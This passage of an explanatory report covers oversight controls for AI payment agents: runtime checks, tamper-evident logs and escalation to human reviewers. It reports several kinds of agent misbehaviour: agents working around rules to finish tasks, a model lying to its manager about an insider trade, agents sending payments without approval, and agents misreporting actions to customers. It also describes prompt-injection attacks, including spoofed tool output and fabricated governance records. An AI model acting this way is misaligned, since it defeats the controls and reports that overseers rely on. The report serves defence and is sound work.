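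Some developers want to train models to accept a refusal. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published on 14 September 2026, would make the company's models treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that could finish a task only by working around a rule would have to fail the task. Under such a code, the treasury agent would leave the £12,000 invoice unpaid on Friday and tell the finance team why. The agent's employer might have to pay a late fee, but it could still rely on the limit.

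No model follows the code yet. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to revise the code in late 2026, after a public consultation, and to use it in developing models from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, and training doesn't always produce the behaviour a developer wants. A model also has to recognise a workaround before it can refuse it, which is harder when the workaround is a polite email about an invoice than when it is a hack.

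Companies can adopt part of the idea now. The manufacturer could change the agent's goal from "pay every invoice on time" to "pay every invoice on time or tell the clerk why not", so the agent has an honest way to finish. This change takes little work and probably helps, but it is not enough by itself, since many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though they could report the problem.

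### Can a better list solve the problem?

The simplest reply to these objections is to keep the set of tools small. The mandate already limits the treasury agent to four tools, and the agent would be safer still without email. If it sends ten emails a day and a clerk could write each in three minutes, removing the tool would add half an hour to the clerk's day. The agent could then no longer accept a price, disclose a balance or ask a supplier to split an invoice. Nearly all the harm it could still do would involve payments, which the company can cap. This is probably worthwhile for a company with 30 payments a day, but a larger firm would lose much more of the benefit of having an agent.

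A firm could also list effects instead of tools:

| Entry that names a tool | Entry that names an effect |
|---|---|
| May release payments | Money may go only to accounts on file for at least 30 days, and at most £50,000 in any seven days, by any route |
| May email suppliers | No message may agree to a price or quantity, or state a bank balance |
| May use the browser | May download files from 30 named websites, but may not place orders or change settings |

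These entries stay accurate for longer. The words "by any route" cover an emailed request to the bank, a payment through the browser and any tool the company adds next year. The drawback is that something has to predict each action's effect before it happens. A bank can enforce the rule on payments fairly easily if it controls every way money can leave the account. The rule on emails needs a person or another AI model to read each message, and either can misjudge it. Effects that depend on somebody else's system, such as the packaging supplier's inbox, may be impossible to predict. A list of effects therefore works only if software evaluates the policies for each proposed action.

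The remaining option is to use one narrow agent for each task. One agent could read invoices, a second could make payments and a third could write emails. Malicious text in an invoice would then reach an agent that cannot make payments. IMDA recommends this approach for OpenClaw, preferring several agents with narrow rules to a single "all-powerful" one. It also warns that the number of possible outcomes grows quickly when agents work together.

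Splitting the work among three agents does not by itself shrink the action space, because together they have all the tools the single agent had. The gain depends on what they can pass to each other. If the invoice agent sends the payment agent a free-text summary, that summary can carry malicious text. If it can send only a supplier token, an invoice number and an amount, it is far harder to pass on an instruction. The payment agent can then compare those three values with the purchase order without needing to read anything a supplier wrote.

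## Checking each proposed action before it takes effect

Rules about effects only work if software applies them to every action the agent proposes. A runtime check is an automatic test that runs after the agent decides on an action and before it takes effect. The check can use the action's inputs, the circumstances and the agent's earlier actions. A permitted-action list always treats "release a payment" the same way, whereas a runtime check can allow a £9,000 payment to a supplier on Monday and block another £9,000 payment to the same supplier on Tuesday because somebody changed the supplier's account number overnight.

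Brokers already check orders before they take effect, but mostly on price, size and total. An agent that chooses its own steps also needs checks on who receives the money, why, and on what evidence.

### SAFR, a design from Singapore

On 3 July 2026, MAS published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which proposes a standard form for such checks. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, helped write the white paper. Boksic's employer sells software that records the traffic SAFR would need to check.

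SAFR is neither regulation nor supervisory guidance, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR does not anticipate the direction of future guidance. In its legal commentary *Singapore*, however, Charltons Quantum advises firms to assume that future inspections will cover SAFR, because MAS's earlier AI frameworks began as voluntary work with industry and later shaped its supervision. This is a prediction, but a bank in Singapore would be sensible to plan for such inspections.

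Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance* quotes the white paper's premise that human oversight of each action is "operationally impossible" because agents make so many decisions so quickly. This is nearly true of the manufacturer's parent group, with its 2,000 payments a day, but the manufacturer's own clerk could check every payment. A small company may therefore want a runtime check mainly to help its clerk.

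Under SAFR, every proposed action comes with a structured record, which the paper calls a governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes it as a single record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. It also includes a trace of the tool calls the agent made, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. For one of the treasury agent's payments, the record might look like this:

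| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The treasury agent, under its registered identity |
| Action | Release £4,000 to supplier 217, dated Thursday |
| Reason | Invoice 8841 is due on Friday |
| Evidence | The invoice and the matching purchase order |
| Trace | Read the balance, read the invoice, found the purchase order, prepared the payment |

Four components then deal with the record:

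1. Agent identity matches the action to a registered agent before anything else happens.
2. The controls repository holds the firm's rules, which come from its own policies, regulation, product terms and customers' mandates.
3. The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and chooses an outcome.
4. The audit log stores every decision in a form that reveals later changes.

Some checks have definite answers, such as whether a payment would breach an exposure limit. Others concern the AI itself, such as whether the agent's evidence is good enough, and often produce only a probability. Banks are looking for more signals of this second kind. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, reports on a research system that flags agents about to do something risky. A bank could use such a flag to refer an action to a person, but should not rely on it in place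 of a payment limit.

The disposition engine can deny a proposed action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or observe it, which means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. Boksic lists five factors that affect this decision: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

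Other designs use similar outcomes. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* has "allow", "deny", "escalate" and "warn". BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a banking industry design, can allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval, and BIAN adds a quarantine that holds a suspicious task for review. "Observe" and "warn" are of little use for an immediate payment, because the money has gone by the time anyone looks. They suit the treasury agent better, because it dates every payment at least two business days ahead, so the clerk can still cancel.

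### Two ways to install the check

A firm can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent itself produces the record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the calls that an existing agent makes to outside systems.

| | Agent produces the record | Gateway intercepts the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the agent | Its developer must build this in | Few or none |
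| What the check receives | The action, the reason and the evidence | The action and its inputs |
| Main weakness | The agent may leave things out or get them wrong | The reason may be missing |

The manufacturer bought its agent and can't change the code, so it would probably use a gateway. A bank that builds its own agents could add reporting to their code and also use a gateway, then compare what each agent reports with the calls the gateway intercepted.

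According to Fintech News Singapore, the white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Industry members have applied the framework to payments and treasury operations, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. As in the manufacturer's case, the treasury agents carry out routine transactions within preset mandates. These examples show that large firms find the design usable, but they are not controlled tests of how many bad actions it stops.

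### Three payments and the rules that decide them

The manufacturer could turn its treasury agent's mandate into the following rules. The software reads them from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies.

```
CHECK a proposed payment:

  DENY if the agent is unregistered or its mandate has expired
  DENY if the supplier is not on file
  DENY if the supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days
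  DENY if the company has already paid or scheduled this invoice
  DENY if the payment date is less than 2 business days ahead
  DENY if scheduled payments plus this one would take the
       balance below £200,000

  ESCALATE if the company has never paid this account number
  ESCALATE if the invoice does not match a purchase order
  ESCALATE if the payment date is over 7 days before the due date
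  ESCALATE if the whole invoice is above £10,000
  ESCALATE if this supplier would get over £10,000 in any 7 days
  ESCALATE if the agent would pay out over £50,000 in any 7 days

  OBSERVE if the amount is over twice this supplier's usual invoice

  Otherwise AUTO-EXECUTE

In every case, write the record and the outcome to the log.
```

Three payments that look much alike to the agent then have different outcomes:

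| Proposed payment | What the company's files show | Rule that decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 to the packaging supplier | 60 earlier payments to the same account, and a matching purchase order | No rule objects | Auto-execute |
| £2,300 to a haulier | The clerk added the haulier to the file last week | Never paid this account number | Escalate |
| £9,000 to a machine parts supplier | The account number changed nine days ago | Bank details changed in the last 30 days | Deny |

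The clerk confirms the haulier's account number by phone and approves the payment. For the machine parts supplier, the clerk has to take over. If a fraudster requested the change, the invoice and the supplier file now match, and a reviewer who compared them would probably approve the payment. A refusal makes the clerk start again by ringing the supplier on an older number. In general, a firm's choice between these outcomes depends on its escalation conditions.

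A fraudster who waits 31 days gets past the 30-day rule, but the payment still goes to the clerk for review because the company has never paid that account number. The rules also handle two problems that the permitted-action list could not. If the agent tries to pay a genuine £9,000 invoice six weeks early, the rule on due dates sends it to the clerk. If the agent persuades a supplier to reissue a £12,000 invoice as two for £6,000, the first payment may go through, but the second would take total payments to that supplier above £10,000.

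These rules use only facts from the company's own files and the payment itself. They ignore the agent's explanation for the payment, so a malicious invoice can't influence the check through that explanation. A false invoice from a genuine supplier could still pass if it matched a real purchase order for goods that never arrived. The company could also require a delivery record, but this depends on warehouse staff entering it correctly.

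### What the audit log has to keep

SAFR's audit log stores the mandate, the outcome, the rules behind the outcome, the time each stage took and the record as the agent or gateway submitted it. Boksic says the log should be independent of anyone with an interest in how events look afterwards. The treasury agent and the supplier that sold it should therefore have no access to the log.

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* specifies a hash chain for records of agents' sessions, which is a common way to make tampering with a log detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and changing even one character gives a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone later changes a £9,000 payment to £900, the entry's new hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

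Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The company can prevent this by sending the latest hash, a single line of text, to its auditor each evening. These hashes are enough to prove later that nobody rewrote the earlier entries, and the auditor doesn't have to read the log or store any payment data.

The log should include refused actions, because they show what the agent attempted. It should also record which version of the rules applied. Otherwise, an investigator in June may test a March payment against rules that didn't exist when it was made. The agent's stated reason for an action is less reliable evidence. In the insider trading experiment, GPT-4 usually gave its manager a false reason for the trade, and a log would have recorded that false reason.

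Escalations need records too. SAFR's paper criticizes current escalations, which are often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. Knight Capital's unread warning emails were similar. If the log shows when a reviewer received a payment for review, what they saw and when they answered, the firm can spot a missed escalation within hours.

### How much the checks block in tests

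In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks every tool call against a set of permission rules. An AI model writes the first set from the user's request, before reading any outside text. If a clerk asks the agent to pay three invoices, the rules might allow it to read those three files and pay those three suppliers. Any call the rules do not mention fails the check.

Information found during a task often calls for different rules, so the model may propose changes. A solver, a program that can compare two sets of rules exactly, checks whether the new set allows anything the old one did not. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval. If deceptive text in an invoice leads the model to propose a new payee, the payee therefore can't be added without approval.

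Shi and colleagues tested Progent with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers use prompt injection against the agent.

| How Progent was set up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First set of rules only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Every change accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every added permission | 0% |

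The agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models resist more attacks on their own. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without any defence, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

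A badly designed defence can prevent an agent from completing much of its useful work. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 78% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with no defence but only 34% with a detector that scans incoming text for hidden instructions. Shi and colleagues found that this detector raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. The benchmark also has flaws. In one task, the attacker's text replaces the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, and no defence can recover the bill.

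CaMeL, another system from 2025, restricts the agent's plan as well as its individual calls. A model that has seen only the user's request writes a short program for the whole task, and data that arrives later can fill in values but can't add steps. For example, an invoice could change how much the program pays but couldn't add a step that emails the bank.

In this design, the model must be given the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that agents completed a reasonable share of tasks only after researchers added a description of the result format to every tool. Adding these descriptions is a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools, but a company would have to repeat it whenever its bank changed the format of a result.

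Later systems check more closely where each input came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two kinds of rule on AgentDojo. An information-flow rule rejects any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. This would block every payment by the treasury agent, because it reads an invoice before each one. A provenance rule checks the source of the specific inputs to an action. It could require the account number to come from the supplier file but allow the invoice number to come from the invoice.

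*ActGov* (2026) combines provenance with the history of the task and the permissions the task needs. It uses an AI model only for narrow jobs, such as labelling an input's source, and makes the decision with fixed rules. A mistaken label can still produce a wrong decision, but malicious text has much less opportunity to affect the decision than if the model judged the whole action.

### A test in a simulated bank

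The largest test in a banking setting is by Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*. Uchibeke's company makes the check, so it has an interest in the result. It ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into paying someone it should not. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models, with and without a check on each payment. These are the results for the three versions of the bank that allowed payments only to approved recipients:

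| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The result of zero payments to unlisted recipients is less impressive than it looks, because the check and the test use the same list. Any number above zero would have meant a bug. The test is still useful because it shows that the software worked under attack and that permitted payments continued.

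The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and 112 of them relied on one trick. The attackers typed a message that imitated the output of the bank's verification tool, as if the tool had already approved the recipient. This worked on seven of the 14 models. It didn't work on the check, because the check looked up the recipient itself and ignored the conversation. A company should build its own checks the same way.

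Uchibeke did not judge whether the permitted payments were legitimate. In one version of the bank, the agent tried to make a payment in 79% of runs, nearly always to the approved recipient, although every message came from someone trying to cheat it. A real supplier who sent false invoices would benefit from this weakness. The test also had no honest customers, so it can't show how often the check would block a legitimate payment.

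*APEX* (2026) gives a small example of that drawback. It tested a spending policy for agents that buy access to online services. The policy blocked all 20 attempts to reuse an old payment and cut total spending from $550 to $400. But in normal use, half the requests failed because the budget was too small and ran out after ten.

Checks add little delay to payments. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds per check, while a typical run took 8 to 67 seconds, depending on the model. In *APEX*, a request took 87 milliseconds with the policy and 8 without it. At 53 milliseconds each, checking the parent group's 2,000 daily payments would take less than two minutes. The delay would matter more in high-speed trading, because a 53-millisecond check that handled one order at a time could clear about 19 orders a second, while Knight Capital's router made roughly 1,500 trades a second.

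It is less clear whether checks help agents that nobody is attacking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple rules can help an agent finish more tasks by blocking mistakes that would silently corrupt a database and make the task impossible. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested similar rules on the tau2-bench benchmark and found no significant effect. The benefit probably depends on how many mistakes the tools would otherwise accept. For example, a rule against duplicate payments adds nothing if the payment tool already refuses them.

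### Someone has to write the rules

The check can only be as good as its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people can easily get wrong. Having a model write the rules saves work, but the model can make mistakes too. With model-written rules, most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attackers' tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of ordinary tools. Rules that people wrote by hand, using extra knowledge of the tasks, stopped every attack.

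The manufacturer has an advantage because it knows its suppliers and its rules fit on one page. A bank with hundreds of products would need thousands of rules, some of which would contradict each other. The bank should test every rule change against a few months of past payments before using it. If a new rule would have blocked 40 genuine payments in March, the bank can find that out in an afternoon without delaying any real payments.

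### When the agent describes its own actions

A check that relies on the agent's own record can approve an action because of false information in that record. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper recognises that a skilled attacker could use hidden instructions to make an agent submit a fabricated but consistent record. For example, the record for a false invoice might list a purchase order that the agent never opened.

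The remedy is to compare the agent's record with one the agent does not control. If the trace includes a reading of purchase order 5512, the purchasing system should have its own entry for that reading. Boksic recommends this comparison, and the argument is sound, although his employer would profit from it. Reasons are harder to verify than events because no system has an independent record of why the agent chose to pay today, so the rules should depend on the reason as little as possible.

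### Actions that never reach the gateway

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. The treasury agent could bypass it by using a browser to make a payment on the bank's website. An agent may also make one permitted call to run a program, which may then open files or send data without making any further tool calls.

*ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test defences only at the level of tool calls. It instead enforces rules in the operating system, which a program must go through to open a file or a network connection. This covers much more, but the operating system handles files and connections and cannot recognise an invoice, so a company would still need the payment rules.

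The simplest protection for payments is to store the bank login only in the gateway, so that the agent has no other way to release money. The gateway can then stop a payment before it goes out. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, notes that many firms can already score a risk but have nothing in the live process that would stop the action.

ISACA warns that the check can become a new point of failure, so the firm also has to decide what happens if it breaks down. BIAN's protocol blocks every action until the check works again. This is the right choice for the manufacturer, whose clerk can make urgent payments by hand. A bank that moves money for thousands of customers would need a backup copy of the check, because blocking everything for an hour could do more damage than a few wrong payments.

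### Harm spread over several steps

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that most defences judge one tool call at a time, but an attacker can combine ordinary calls into a harmful sequence. The manufacturer's rules catch split invoices because they count earlier payments, but they would not stop the treasury agent from reading the balance and then emailing it to a supplier.

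A rule can cover several steps if the software keeps a record of them. For example, once the agent has read the balance, a rule could block any email to a supplier until a new task begins. The study tested such rules by replaying recorded agent runs, to compare several sets of rules on identical behaviour. It concluded that the rules depend on reliable records of where each piece of data came from. An audit log that stores only the final payment would not be enough.

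Such rules also raise many false alarms. The study's generic rules fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026). The treasury agent reads the balance before almost every payment run and often emails suppliers afterwards, so the rule above would interrupt it nearly every day. Rules that a company writes for its own work should raise fewer false alarms. But if the parent group's rules stopped 29.3% of its 2,000 daily payments, a person would have to review about 590 harmless payments a day.

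## When an agent must hand a decision to a person

A clerk who reviews 590 harmless payments a day will have little attention left for a harmful one, so a company needs to choose its escalation conditions carefully. An escalation condition specifies when the agent must stop and pass the decision to a reviewer, a person who may approve, change or refuse the action. The treasury agent's rules contain six, such as an invoice above £10,000 or an account the company has never paid, but they don't cover a suspected crime, an instruction that contradicts a contract, or an invoice too blurred to read.

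### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example | What can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | An invoice for £12,000 | Software |
| Irreversibility | An immediate payment | Software, if the firm has labelled each tool in advance |
| Novelty | A first payment to an account, or the first use of a new tool | Software, from past records |
| Conflict | The clerk says to pay now, but the contract says to pay after delivery | The agent or a second AI model |
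| Legal duty | A bank customer's transfers suggest money laundering, or a customer mentions having no money for food | Software for matches with official lists; the agent or a second model for conversations |
| Low confidence | A scan on which the total could be £1,800 or £7,800 | The agent or a second model |
| Unusual pattern | Six suppliers move to accounts at the same bank in one week | Software that records every agent's actions |

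Ordinary software should check every escalation trigger it can, because AI models are bad at checking some simple ones. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models of moderate size through 3,120 conversations at a simulated bank. The agent had to escalate any refund claim for an unauthorised payment more than 13 months old. Agents failed to do so 60 times, and most of their failures involved rules that required counting days or months. Ordinary software counts months reliably, so a bank should have it calculate the claim's age and trigger the escalation.

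To escalate irreversible actions to a person, a firm has to label its tools by how easily their effects can be undone before the agent uses them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, largely on this basis. Reading records is the first class and moving money is the ninth. The last class, creating other agents or giving them credentials, extends what the whole system can do. A firm shouldn't apply such a scale mechanically, since an edit to a supplier's account number would probably count as reversible even though it could send payments to the wrong account.

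Spotting conflicts and unclear documents requires a system that can interpret text. The agent itself may misread the text, so a second model can help. When Huyut had a second copy of the same model check each action and message, rule violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations, and agents did not refuse more legitimate requests. The second copy didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates.

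A disagreement between two systems can also trigger an escalation. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 possible frauds that a conventional model had already scored, and gave the right verdict in 39. The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent contradicted a confident score. The rule escalated two cases, both of which the agent had got wrong, but let the other 19 wrong verdicts through automatically.

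A legal duty to escalate applies whatever the review costs. An employee of a British bank who suspects money laundering must report it to the bank's nominated officer, and telling the customer about the report can be a crime. Agents usually explain what they are doing, which could put the bank in serious trouble here. The agent should report the suspicion to the nominated officer and give the customer only wording that the bank has approved.

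Firms that split work among several agents can also get needless escalations. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) describes a customer who has the same name as a politically exposed person, which is someone, such as a minister, whom banks must check more closely. The customer's date of birth and nationality differ from that person's, so the right decision is to clear the match. If the agent that collects those details doesn't pass them on, the next agent escalates the match needlessly. The record that agents pass to each other should therefore include the facts that clear a customer as well as those that raise suspicion.

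No list of triggers will cover everything, so the firm must also decide what happens to an action that no rule mentions. The treasury agent's rules let a payment go ahead in that case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which software blocks what the rules forbid, allows what they permit, and sends everything else to a person. This is safer when something unexpected happens, but it takes more staff time. With 30 payments a day, the manufacturer could probably manage the extra reviews.

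### The loss at which a review pays for itself

A company can calculate the amount above which a person should review an action, using six quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if it is wrong
- d, the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- c, the cost of the review
- f, the chance that the reviewer refuses a sound action
- B, the value the company loses when that happens

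Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With one, it pays c, still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, and sometimes loses B by refusing a sound action. A review is worthwhile when the first cost is larger than the second:

pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives the rule:

**escalate when p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B**

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong (p = 0.002), the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a review costs £15, which pays for 36 minutes at £25 an hour. The reviewer also refuses 2% of sound payments, at a cost of £200 each. The right side is then about £19 and the left side is 0.0012 × L, so the company should escalate when the possible loss exceeds about £15,800. These numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold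 moves a lot when they change:

| Situation | p | d | c | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 0.2% | 60% | £15 | £15,800 |
| The reviewer catches fewer errors | 0.2% | 20% | £15 | £47,500 |
| A two-minute check that catches few errors | 0.2% | 20% | £0.83 | £12,100 |
| A first payment to a new account | 5% | 60% | £15 | £630 |

The last row shows why novelty is a useful trigger for review. If one in 20 first payments is wrong, a review pays for itself on payments of £630 or more, so the clerk should check the new haulier's £2,300 invoice even though it is well below the £10,000 limit.

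The two-minute check is worth making at lower amounts than the thorough one because it takes less time. Above about £17,700, the thorough check is better because the extra errors it catches are worth more than the extra time.

In the second row, reviewers catch only 20% of errors. Each review achieves less, so under the formula they receive fewer payments to review, even though payments between £15,800 and £47,500 are no safer than before. A company in this position needs better reviews or tighter limits, and it can find out whether it has this problem only by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

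C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses a simpler version of this problem for machines that recognise patterns such as printed letters. The machine should refuse to classify a letter if its best guess is too likely to be wrong, and the cut-off depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a refusal. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same idea to AI models. An agent should escalate when its confidence falls below 1 − c/L. This is the formula above for a perfect reviewer, who catches every error (d = 1) and never refuses a sound action (f = 0). If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% confident.

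They prove that this threshold minimises the average cost if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. They also prove that any consistent bias in that confidence raises the cost. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar result for agents that pass work to stronger models, and identifies confident mistakes as the main problem.

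An agent that makes payments must be very well calibrated. If a review costs £15 and a wrong payment could lose £4,000, the agent should hand the decision to a person unless it is at least 99.6% sure the payment is right. It would have to distinguish reliably between being 99.5% and 99.7% sure.

### Where the formula misleads

The company rarely knows p. If one payment in 500 is wrong, a clerk who checks 500 payments perfectly still has a 37% chance of finding no errors. A clean sample of that size is consistent with an error rate as high as 0.6%, so a finance director who concludes from it that the agent makes no errors may be wrong. At 0.6%, the threshold would be about £5,300 instead of £15,800. A small company should treat any threshold from this formula as a rough guide.

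The formula also treats each action as separate, but an agent's errors often repeat. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's new invoice layout and overpays by £400 each time. No single overpayment comes near the threshold, but 200 of them would cost £80,000. For the first invoice in a new layout, the company should therefore set L at the total loss if the error repeats, which is easily enough to justify a review.

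Averages are a poor guide to losses that a company can't survive. The manufacturer's current account holds £312,000, and a wrong payment of £300,000 could leave it unable to pay wages. The formula would send that payment to a reviewer, but a reviewer who misses 40% of errors could still approve it. The company needs a hard limit for payments of that size.

### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent's doubts are a useful trigger for escalation only if they are related to its mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished work on 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that it was correct. Agents built on the same models had done the work.

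| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the models to look for bugs before answering reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad work, so it was no better at telling them apart. The other two models seemed to improve at this, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

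*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. It concludes that the confidence scores can rank an agent's work but can't serve as probabilities without correction. Each day, a finance team could have the clerk check the five payments about which the agent was least confident. The team shouldn't let the agent skip a required review by reporting that it is 99.9% sure.

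Models also differ greatly in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. They told the models how accurate such predictions tended to be. GPT-5 mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5 nano still escalated half the time when it was about 91%. A company that switched from one to the other could overwhelm its reviewers or leave them idle, which is another reason for a mandate to expire when the model changes.

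Two simple changes in the same experiment raised GPT-5 mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. The researchers told the model that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, and they gave it more time to reason. However, the model had an accuracy figure to work from, which a treasury agent usually lacks.

Agents do worse when they have to notice that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39% when it had to ask for the missing ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% and obtained only 23% of the missing facts. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved both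 its questions and its results, so the weakness is probably not permanent.

Even agents that ask questions may ask them late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came, on average, about halfway through their actions. Asking that late is harmless when drafting a report, but in a payment run half the money might already have been sent.

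Agents are most likely to break limits that their instructions leave out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models in 20,160 runs. When the instructions included every restriction, agents kept to them in 98.7% of runs. When the researchers left the restrictions out, agents still finished the task 77.5% of the time but kept to the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. The test is harsh because agents had to ask to learn the missing restrictions, but they rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised compliance to only 9.4%. A finance director should therefore assume that an agent will break a limit it hasn't been given.

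Agents sometimes recognise a gap in their instructions and invent something to fill it, as *AppWorld-UL* describes (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026). *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and an agent should complete one but stop or ask in the other. The best of 17 models handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool.

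The models in that study were no more careful when their actions would change something than when they were only writing a report. In one case where they should have stopped, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

Tests of newer models in a banking setting gave slightly better results. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) had four models do the work of two simulated banks and checked, in nine of the tasks, whether the agents had approval for the exact transactions they carried out.

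| Model | Attempts in which the agent carried out the transaction | Attempts without matching approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 |

In 31 of these 41 breaches, the agent acted without any approval. In five more it paid more than the approved amount, and in the last five it paid $20.47 too little, an error most managers would forgive. In the most worrying case, Gemini had approval to send $43,650 and had asked to send more. It read that this request was still pending, then sent $51,800.

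Grok's clean record shows that a model can learn to wait for approval, but a company does not need to rely on this. It can lock the payment release tool until software finds an approval for the same payee and amount. Overall, the evidence supports using software to trigger most handoffs to a person and treating an agent's own questions as a useful addition.

### What the reviewer receives

If a £12,000 invoice is due on Friday, the treasury agent might escalate it on Monday with a request like this:

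| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for escalation, written by the software | The invoice is £2,000 above the agent's limit |
| Proposed action | Pay £12,000 to supplier 88, to an account on file since 2019, dated Friday |
| Evidence | The original invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record |
| What remains unclear | The delivery record shows 38 boxes, but the invoice charges for 40 |
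| Agent's explanation | The invoice is due on Friday |
| Choices | Approve, change the amount or date, or refuse |
| Who may decide | The clerk until noon on Wednesday, then the finance director |
| If nobody answers | The software refuses the payment at 4 p.m. on Wednesday and tells both of them |

When an agent hands a decision to a person, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds AI models, recommends showing that person the software's own reason before the agent's explanation, because an agent can describe a dangerous action calmly. It also suggests that a notification on a locked phone should let people refuse a risky request but not approve it. A finance director in a taxi could then refuse a payment from the notification but would have to open the documents to approve one.

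The facts in the request should come from the company's systems. In Huyut's simulated bank, 26% of the agents' rule violations came with a message telling the customer that the agent had not taken the action. A reviewer who read only those conversations would have concluded that the agents had behaved well.

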